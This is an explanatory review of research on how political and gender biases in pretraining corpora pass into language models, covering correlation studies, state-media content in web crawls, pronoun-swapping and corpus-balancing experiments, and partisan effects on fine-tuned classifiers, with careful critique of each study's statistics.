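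Most of the models gave answers that favored the four left-leaning policies and opposed free markets, budget cuts and restrictions on migration. Ceron and colleagues then compared each model's eight scores with those of its training data using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
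|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after instruction tuning | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference alignment | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, the final version | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

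The average is 0.88. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. Pythia's answers also slightly favored restricting migration, although the Pile leans slightly against it.

### Why a correlation of 0.88 is weaker than it looks

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, so the intervals are wide. The average also counts OLMo 3 five times. Averaging within each model family first gives 0.82.

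A bigger problem is that supporting four of the policies counts as left-wing and supporting the other four counts as right-wing. Any left-leaning corpus or model will therefore tend to score positive on the first four and negative on the rest. A hypothetical model that scored exactly +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than that of Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A correlation of 0.88 is thus good evidence that the corpus and the model both lean left, but poor evidence that the model has picked up the corpus's particular mix of opinions. The law and order result gives a little support for the stronger claim, since most of the corpora and most of the models have only a weak stance on that issue.

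The corpora are also too similar to show which one a model learned from. The stance scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it never trained on, must be between about 0.84 and 0.91.

The base models provide the most useful evidence. OLMo 3 leaned the same way before instruction tuning as it did afterwards, so post-training can't be the only source of its lean. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model forms during pretraining. They acknowledge that base models answer political questions inconsistently and that OLMo 3 is the only family for which they had data from every stage.

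### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

A test with more data points found a weaker relationship. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. The researchers searched five corpora for documents relevant to each case. For a case about methods of execution, a search for terms such as "lethal injection" returned 206 documents from Dolma, an earlier version of OLMo 3's corpus. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. The researchers also prompted eight models 30 times for an opinion on each case, and compared the answers with the corpora and with a survey of the US public.

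Two versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus. Even at the higher correlation, Dolma accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases. Both versions matched Dolma significantly more closely than they matched Democratic or Republican respondents. A general leaning towards one party therefore explains the answers on these cases less fully than it explains those on the eight policies.

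Not every model fitted the pattern. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any of the corpora, perhaps because it was also trained on political text in other languages. Llama 3 70B matched Democratic respondents about as well as it matched RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data. GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, had significant correlations with three of the public corpora. OpenAI may have used similar web text, or the correlations may have arisen because a language model rated the documents and language models tend to respond to these cases similarly.

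Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found some of their highest correlations with post-training data. The difference may come from the questions used in the studies, since instruction-tuning sets contain many examples that touch on minority rights but probably few on the details of particular court cases.

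The left lean of web text is better established for social issues than for economic ones. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 sensitive topics in C4, using a language model to annotate the text from the viewpoints of several political personas. The text leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. In RefinedWeb and the Pile, however, documents opposing free-market policies outnumber supporting ones by almost three to one. C4 may be more balanced, or the choice of topics and annotation method may explain the difference.

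Some older models leaned the other way. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) found early pretrained models in all four quadrants of the political compass, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views separately. BERT models were generally more socially conservative than GPT models. The researchers suggest this may be because BERT learned partly from books, which tend to be less liberal than modern web text.

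### State media and a test of cause

Governments write some of the text in training corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large filtered collection of English web pages, for state media. They used a broad definition that includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media made up 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Within that small share, outlets under government control went from 39% to 93%. The last jump, in 2024 and 2025, came mostly from independent outlets blocking the crawlers that collect web pages. Controlled outlets therefore supplied about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, so their dominance within state media reflects the disappearance of the alternatives more than any flood of propaganda. (Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels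 the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

Crawler blocking may also be changing the mix of domestic political views in web text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 18.5% of US websites with a politically balanced audience block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. This should make newer corpora more partisan but leave the ratio of left to right about the same.

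State media supply a far larger share of web text in some other languages. Li and colleagues found that the share is 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those searched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

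Waight and colleagues then changed the training text to test for a causal effect, which the correlational studies could not do. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. The researchers then gave all three ordinary post-training in English, asked each 144 questions in Chinese about China, and compared the answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

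After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where no effect would mean 50%. Unscripted news and random web pages had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra pretraining and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese, and to some extent in English.

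This is good evidence that political text can cause a political stance in a model, and that the stance can survive later instruction tuning. But the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The scripted articles were concentrated near the end of training, and the model had little other Chinese text to counteract them. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would be scattered among hundreds of millions of other documents.

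Evidence from commercial models is consistent with the experiment, though less direct. Several of them could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests they had seen the phrases in training. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Independent Chinese writers might also be more positive about China than English-speaking ones, which would produce the same gap. To address this, Waight and colleagues tested languages spoken mostly in one country. They covered 37 such countries, and in those with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

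### Evidence for a weaker link

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about geopolitics. The researchers compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question so that a habit of picking the first answer wouldn't look like a preference.

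Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China as a base model, with log-odds of −0.15. After post-training it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Asking the base model in Chinese barely changed its score. All three Western models became less favourable to China after post-training, and three of the four Chinese ones became more favourable. The researchers classed six of the seven base models as close to neutral, although they included a score of −0.73, or about 2 to 1 against China, in that category. They excluded the seventh because its supposed base version may already have been trained on some instruction data.

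This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining text determines which country a model favors. But Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Waight and colleagues measured their models only after post-training, so pretraining may create an association while post-training determines whether it appears in the output. The subject may matter too, since judging an airspace dispute is different from describing a country's political system. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 writing requests on US and Chinese issues, found support for both explanations. The language of the prompt mattered most on China-related issues, while the developer's country better predicted bias on US governance and foreign policy.

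A base model may not have a single political stance to measure. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of 84 sentences to complete. The base model called abortion access a right and "Medicare for All" a disaster, while the instruction-tuned version presented several perspectives on every political prompt. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree, a criticism that applies to the 239 statements and the 32 court cases. Forcing a choice does make a model look more opinionated than it is in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why the choices so often lean left.

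The link also looks weak in one fine-tuning experiment. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning and prompt wording both changed models' scores on the test, but politically rich datasets did not shift the scores differently from neutral ones. A change in a model's political score after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that the model learned the politics of the new data. Researchers also need to compare it with the same model fine-tuned on non-political text.

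## How do training corpora portray women and men, and what happens when the text is changed?

Words for men outnumber words for women in the English corpora that researchers have counted, and one widely used collection mentions men's jobs far more often than women's. Models pick up gender stereotypes early in pretraining. When researchers swapped or balanced the pronouns in the text and trained again, the models' bias scores fell, so at least part of the bias comes from the text. But word counts poorly predict how strong a particular association will be.

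### Counting women and men

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted male and female words in two corpora. The first, the BabyLM corpus, is a research collection of about 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The second is a reconstruction of BERT's training text, about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and books.

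| Corpus | Male words | Female words | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 2.07% | 1.03% | 2.0 |
| BERT (reconstructed) | 1.83% | 1.30% | 1.4 |

Both corpora are far smaller than the web text used to train current models, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the imbalance than of its present size.

Word counts also don't show how the text describes people. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined this in OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of documents in which annotators marked the phrases that refer to the same person or thing. Over 80% of the people that the documents call "he" or "she" were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. If men's share of mentions is also over 80%, men get more than eight job titles for every one that women get. Developers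 use OntoNotes to train programs for a specific task, not for pretraining, but both patterns held across all its genres.

### Two tests for gender stereotypes

Most of the experiments on gender use one or both of two tests. Zhao and colleagues built the first, WinoBias, to test *coreference resolution*, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. One of its sentences is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," and its partner has "he" instead of "she". The developer disliked the design in both versions, so the pronoun's gender should make no difference. In the labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, only 20% of US developers were women, so the version with "he" is *pro-stereotypical* and the one with "she" is *anti-stereotypical*. A model is biased if it is more accurate on the pro-stereotypical versions. The full test has 3,160 sentences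 about 40 occupations.

The best coreference program of the time scored 76.0 out of 100 on sentences that matched gender stereotypes and 49.4 on sentences that contradicted them. The gap was about half as large, at 13.5 points, on sentences where the grammar also indicated the answer. Swapping the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents lowered the program's score only slightly, from 66.4 to 65.9. Stereotypes thus affected the program mainly when the text offered few other clues.

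The second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares a stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical one that changes either the group or the description. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50% is supposed to mean no bias. The revised English version has 1,677 pairs, 320 of them about gender.

### When the bias appears

Researchers can follow a bias through training if the developer publishes *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved along the way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints from several model families. The table gives some of their results for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The last column is the model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

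| Point in training | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, all types | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.9% | 46.1% | extremely high |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 59.7% | 54.9% | 13.6 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 63.4% | 58.1% | 6.6 |
| End of pretraining | 64.7% | 59.7% | 4.8 |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 65.6% | 59.7% | 6.2 |

Both bias scores rose during pretraining, with over 80% of the rise in the first 6.8%. After that, they fluctuated without much of a trend.

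The untrained model's gender score was 56.9%, which is a reason to be cautious about using 50% as the standard. An untrained model has random parameters, so its preferences must come from accidental features of the sentences, such as how the tokeniser splits their words. Nearly half of the final model's distance from 50% was there before training began, so the rise of about 8 points is a better estimate of what the model learned from its text. This estimate is still rough, because a score from 320 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. In an additional run with closely spaced checkpoints, the gender score jumped from 58.4% to 64.1% within 1,000 steps.

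Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are common word patterns, which a model picks up in the same way as grammar. To check this, they measured how strongly words go together in the corpus, using *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here *P(u)* and *P(v)* are the frequencies of two words, and *P(u,v)* is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If "nurse" and "she" occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 2, and if they occur together only as often as chance predicts, it is 0. The measure corrects for very common words turning up near almost everything.

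For each test item, the researchers subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the anti-stereotypical wording in the corpus from that of the stereotypical wording. They then compared this difference with the model's preference, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive relationship. From step 2,000 onwards, both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B tended to prefer the stereotypical wording more strongly when the PMI difference was larger.

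Other kinds of model also learn stereotypes early. Trhlik and colleagues found the same quick rise and plateau in a small masked model. van der Wal and colleagues tracked individual words in an LSTM, an older type of network, over 40 passes through 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The word "nurse" acquired a female association earlier than "receptionist", although both had a strong one by the end. The corpus contained "nurse" 783 times and "receptionist" 66 times, which probably explains the difference. The network also came to store most of its information about gender in a single number within each word's representation. That number mainly separated female words from all others, as if male were the default.

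Across 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, performance on the LAMBADA language benchmark correlated at 0.90 with the overall CrowS-Pairs stereotype score and at 0.58 with the gender score. Any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate, so researchers have to change the training text to find out whether a model must learn stereotypes in order to learn the language.

### Swapping the pronouns late in training

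In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) could rerun part of a model's pretraining exactly because they had saved the checkpoints and the order of the training text. They took the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total. The text and its order stayed the same, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this over the last 21% of training.

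Bias fell on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs at every model size. The largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers on WinoBias to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. On CrowS-Pairs too, bias fell most in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Language ability changed little, with only a marginal change in perplexity on LAMBADA.

A reversal like the largest model's suggests that recent text affects a model more than its share of the corpus would imply. In the invented corpus, "he" follows "The surgeon said that" 70% of the time. If "he" disappears from the last 7% of the text, its share over the whole of training falls only to 65%, so by a simple count the model should still strongly prefer it.

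The bias appears in the first 7% of training and then stays level, probably because later text keeps reinforcing it. It isn't fixed at that point, since changing the text in the last 7% of training was enough to weaken or even reverse it.

However, Biderman and colleagues' altered text had almost no masculine pronouns, so a model trained on it could learn to prefer "she" for every occupation. It would then choose the stereotyped pronoun for nurses but not for carpenters, and on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs it would score 50%, the same as a model with no stereotypes. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the models stopped associating particular jobs with a gender. But a general preference for "she" wouldn't push the score on a balanced test below 50%, so it probably doesn't fully explain the largest model's result.

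### Changing only the documents that mention a job

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more selective experiment in *Rewriting History*. They first found WinoBias pairs that a model checkpoint got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other. They then searched the text the model had trained on since an earlier checkpoint for documents that mentioned the jobs in those pairs, and changed every stereotyped pronoun in these documents to the opposite gender. For example, if the model was biased towards "he" for developers, every "he" in a document that mentioned developers became "she". Finally, they went back to the earlier checkpoint and trained the model on that stretch of text again. They did this separately for male- and female-stereotyped jobs, in two sizes of OLMo 2.

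| Model | Stereotype of the jobs | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | male | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| OLMo 2 1B | female | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| OLMo 2 7B | male | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| OLMo 2 7B | female | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

The accuracy gap between the two versions of the sentences shrank in all four cases. The smaller model started out more biased and improved more. A general preference for "she" can't explain these results, because the swap also worked in the other direction, with "he" replacing "she" in documents about female-stereotyped jobs.

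Training on many processors introduces some randomness, so identical reruns produced slightly different models. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore ran each version three times and compared the results with reruns on the original text. They needed this comparison because they had chosen pairs on which the model was biased, and some of those would have looked less biased on a rerun even if the text hadn't changed.

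The evidence is still limited because the test sets are small. With 18 pairs, a single changed answer moves accuracy by almost 6 points. The altered stretches were also short and came early in pretraining, at 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through the rest of training on ordinary text, and the early plateau gives some reason to doubt it.

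### Balancing the whole corpus

Trhlik and colleagues avoided both the one-sided swap and the short stretch of text by training models from scratch on a balanced corpus. They estimate that training a BERT-style model takes over 500 hours of processor time, so they used a small masked model that needs only about 30. They averaged its scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test. Both cover stereotypes about race and religion as well as gender, so the average doesn't isolate the effect on gender bias.

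For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up with longer training. Its bias, which had grown on the original corpus, stopped growing. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

Adding so many near-copies could have affected the model in other ways, so the researchers also trained a version on text in which they had duplicated an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. This version lost the same amount of language ability, but its bias fell only slightly, so balancing the genders caused most of the reduction in bias. The experiment also shows that small models, at least, can learn nearly as much about language from text with fewer stereotypes.

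In a less mechanical method, another language model rewrote the corpus and randomly changed references to gender and race. This reduced bias more than the added copies did and slightly improved language ability, perhaps because the rewriting also fixed some badly written sentences.

Like pronouns, toxic or hateful sentences affected bias. They made up about 3.4% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus, and deleting them reduced bias considerably but slightly weakened language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences weakened language ability by the same amount but reduced bias much less. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases into the new text.

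Developers can also change the mix of sources instead of editing sentences. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus, Dolma 1.7, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Most of the data mixes produced similar patterns of bias. Each result comes from a single model, so part of any difference could be chance. In a separate comparison of ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by up to 3.9 points.

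The same approach works on the data for a specific task. Zhao and colleagues replaced people's names in OntoNotes with placeholders, added a gender-swapped copy of the text, and retrained their coreference program on both. The gap on the harder WinoBias sentences fell from 21.3 points to 5.9. The program also relied on *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words, learned earlier from other text. When the researchers also replaced these with versions adjusted to remove gender bias, the gap fell to 1.1. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The bias had therefore come partly from the task's data and partly from the earlier training.

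### Do models copy the frequency of each word?

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models copy the frequencies in their training data, in which case their gender bias for each word would match the counts of its masculine and feminine forms. The models translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use *diventata* for a woman or *diventato* for a man. The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of every such word. On average, the masculine form accounted for 68% to 71% of occurrences.

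When the main model produced a feminine word, that form was the less common one in the training data 88% of the time in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general tendency toward masculine forms instead of copying the frequencies of individual words.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model's input also included the speaker's voice. When the researchers masked the most relevant parts of the recordings, the gender of the translation flipped in 37% to 47% of cases. A model that produces the feminine *diventata* from a woman's voice may still be following the training frequencies closely, since the relevant frequency is how often each form translates a woman's speech. The result shows that the model uses context, which is consistent with the frequency account.

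The counts allow a better test of whether the model mostly copied each word's frequency. Across the three languages, the masculine form was more common for 1,043 of the 1,152 translated words, and the feminine form was more common for the other 109. The model chose the feminine form for 42% of the first group and 53% of the second. The difference would have been far larger if the model had mostly copied frequency. Even this 11-point difference may only mean that women spoke a larger share of the words in the second group.

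The researchers also removed the audio, leaving the part of the model that predicts each word from the words before it. This part gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, higher than their share of the training data. For example, *diventato* made up 57% of the occurrences of *diventato* and *diventata*, but in one sentence the model gave it a probability of 85% without the audio. With a woman's voice, the model gave 99% to *diventata*. A second type of model, however, gave masculine forms 63% to 64%, slightly less than their share of the data.

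A masculine default like this is consistent with what van der Wal and colleagues found in their LSTM, where female words stood out from everything else. It could also come from generalisation, since a model has little evidence about a rare word except the overall share of men in the text.

Changing word frequencies changes the bias, often in the expected direction, but the count for one word in one corpus predicts the model's behaviour only roughly, because the model also draws on other words and on the context. Balancing the pronouns around "surgeon" may therefore leave much of the bias in place. Nadkarni and colleagues saw something similar with facts. They removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from the stretch of training text just before the point where the model had learned it. The model then got fewer facts right, but its accuracy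 was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer. It had probably learned the rest from earlier text or from documents that link the two words indirectly.

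## Does partisan pretraining text make fine-tuned classifiers unfair?

Training a model further on left- or right-leaning text changes the mistakes it makes after fine-tuning, but mostly by only one or two percentage points. The main evidence is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, an early experiment in which Feng, Park and colleagues traced political bias from a corpus through a pretrained model to a fine-tuned classifier.

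### The political compass test

Feng and colleagues used the political compass test, a public online questionnaire, to see whether partisan text had changed a model's political leaning. The test has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers are converted into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

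The website does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Switching the answer to one statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points or the social score by 0.47, depending on which it affects.

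RoBERTa is a masked language model, so the researchers had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 generated a response to the statement, and another model classified whether the response agreed with it.

### Training on partisan text

The researchers collected six corpora, with left, centre and right versions of both news and Reddit posts. For news they used ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by their politics. For Reddit they used lists of left- and right-leaning forums, with non-political forums as the centre. They used only established media sources because they wanted to know whether text that isn't openly hateful could also produce unfair models. To avoid creating hateful models, they also removed text that a classifier flagged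 as potentially hateful. They then continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus separately and repeated the test.

The models generally moved toward the political leaning of their corpus, but most of the shifts were small. The largest was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. That is equivalent to about 13 of the 43 social answers switching from one extreme to the other. A larger partisan corpus and more passes over it did not push RoBERTa to the ends of the scale, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

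The paper also reports RoBERTa's average social change as 1.60 points for Reddit and 0.64 for news. These can't be the average sizes of the shifts, since a single shift of 6 points would bring the average for three Reddit corpora to at least 2. They may be net changes, in which shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Even the six-point shift may not be entirely political. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a model that strongly disagreed with every statement would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, and one that strongly agreed with every statement would land about as far away on the other side. A change in how readily RoBERTa agrees with any statement could therefore look like a change of opinion. Feng and colleagues tested several paraphrases and prompts, but a paraphrase keeps the statement's meaning, so it wouldn't reveal a general tendency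 to agree or disagree. The next stage of the experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the questionnaire.

### Fine-tuning on identical data

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left or right text. They trained each model to detect hate speech, using two versions of a dataset with labels for the targeted group, and to detect misinformation in political news. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two classes, such as hateful and harmless posts.

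| RoBERTa version | Hate speech, first dataset | Hate speech, second dataset | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Left news | 88.8% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Left Reddit | 88.8% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Right news | 88.5% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Right Reddit | 88.3% | 89.9% | 86.0% |

On hate speech, all the versions scored within a point of each other, so a developer who checked only these scores would see little reason to care about the pretraining text. On misinformation, the two right-leaning versions scored 2 to 3 points lower than the original.

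The hate speech results for each targeted group show more of a pattern:

| Target of the posts | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Muslims | 90.0% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Jews | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Asian people | 91.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
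| Latino people | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Women | 86.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Christians | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Men | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| White people | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

For the first seven groups, the left version scored higher than the right version from the same medium in all 14 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. On a platform that checks 100,000 posts about Black people, a gap of 1.8 points would mean 1,800 more mistakes. The researchers also report that right-leaning models tend to do better on hate speech against dominant groups, but this pattern is less consistent. In the six comparisons for Christians, men and white people, the right version scored higher in four and tied in one. The left version scored higher in the other, for men, by 2.5 points, the largest gap in the table.

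Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed hate speech from false alarms, and the paper's appendix shows that the difference matters. The right-Reddit version caught slightly more of the hate speech against Black people than the left-Reddit version did (87.4% against 87.0%). Its accuracy was lower because 24% of the posts it flagged were harmless, compared with 19%. The likely harm is therefore that moderators would remove more legitimate posts about Black people rather than leave more abuse online. For Christians, the two news versions differed by only 1.8 points in accuracy, but the left version caught 74% of the hate speech and the right version 82%.

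The differences between groups are also larger than most of the differences between left and right. Every version was 4 to 6 points more accurate on posts about Asian people than on posts about men. The partisan corpora can't explain a gap that all four versions share. The gap could come from the original RoBERTa or the fine-tuning data, or the posts about men may be harder to classify.

### Misinformation by news source

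Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, and that right-leaning models do the opposite. However, the test sets for individual outlets seem to have been tiny. The published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 185 texts for CNN, 77 for NPR and only 27 for *National Review*, where a single text changes the score by almost 4 points. Adding up these implied counts gives a steadier picture:

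| RoBERTa version | Five left-leaning outlets (607 texts) | Five right-leaning outlets (222 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left news | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Left Reddit | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| Right news | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Right Reddit | 88.5% | 90.5% |

The two news versions fit the claim, but they differ by only 7 texts for the left-leaning outlets and 8 for the right-leaning ones. The Reddit versions fit only half of it, since the left version did slightly worse than the right version on both kinds of outlet. Some individual results contradict the claim. For example, the right-Reddit version should have done well on NPR but had the lowest score, 84.4% against 92.2% for the left-Reddit version. This is much weaker evidence than the hate speech results, which come from a test set of at least 64,000 posts.

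### What the design can and can't show

All the partisan versions in this study started from the same copy of RoBERTa and had the same fine-tuning data and settings, so apart from chance, only the partisan corpora can explain the differences between them. The experiment therefore supports the causal claim that the effects of a change in pretraining text can survive fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples. Many other studies of bias transfer establish only a correlation.

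It is less clear that the politics of the text was responsible. Left and right forums also differ in topics and slang, and the right-leaning Reddit corpus contained about a third more text than the left-leaning one. Feng and colleagues also trained models on the two centre corpora, but did not fine-tune them as classifiers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the right-leaning versions' lower misinformation scores came from politics and how much came from extra training on a narrow set of sources.

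The effect sizes are also a poor guide to ordinary models. RoBERTa-base has only about 125 million parameters, and its final pretraining text before fine-tuning came entirely from one side. A web corpus mixes both sides with far more neutral text, as the counts by Ceron and colleagues showed. Text seen late in training can have an outsized effect, as the pronoun-swapping experiment on the Pythia models suggested. But a developer's full pretraining run lasts far longer than this extra stage, so a mild lean has more time to affect the model. The experiment also compares all-left text with all-right text, whereas real corpora differ mainly in how far they lean left.

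### Combining partisan models

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose a *partisan ensemble*, which combines the predictions of models with different political leanings. Its balanced accuracy on the two hate speech datasets was 90.2% and 91.8%, compared with 88.8% and 90.2% for the best single partisan model. On misinformation, the ensemble scored 90.9% and the best single model 88.6%. The ensemble therefore made 13% to 20% fewer errors.

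An ensemble multiplies the computation because every text has to go through several models, and people may have to settle the cases where the models disagree. It's also unclear whether political diversity produced the gain in accuracy. Combining several separately trained models usually improves accuracy because their random errors partly cancel out, and the researchers did not test an ensemble of non-partisan models. They also did not break down the ensemble's results by targeted group, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the ensemble is fairer.

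### Political bias in summaries

The effect of pretraining may also depend on how a developer adapts the model. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, studied this with nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all of which can generate text. Each model summarised sets of 20 political tweets, and a classifier labelled each sentence of the summary as left or right. A fair summary would have the same political mix as the tweets. The measure of bias is

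$$\text{bias} = \frac{(L_{\text{tweets}}-R_{\text{tweets}})-(L_{\text{summary}}-R_{\text{summary}})}{2}$$

where *L* and *R* are the left and right shares. Since the two shares add up to 1, this is just the left share of the tweets minus the left share of the summary. A score of −0.2 means that the summary is 20 percentage points further left than the tweets.

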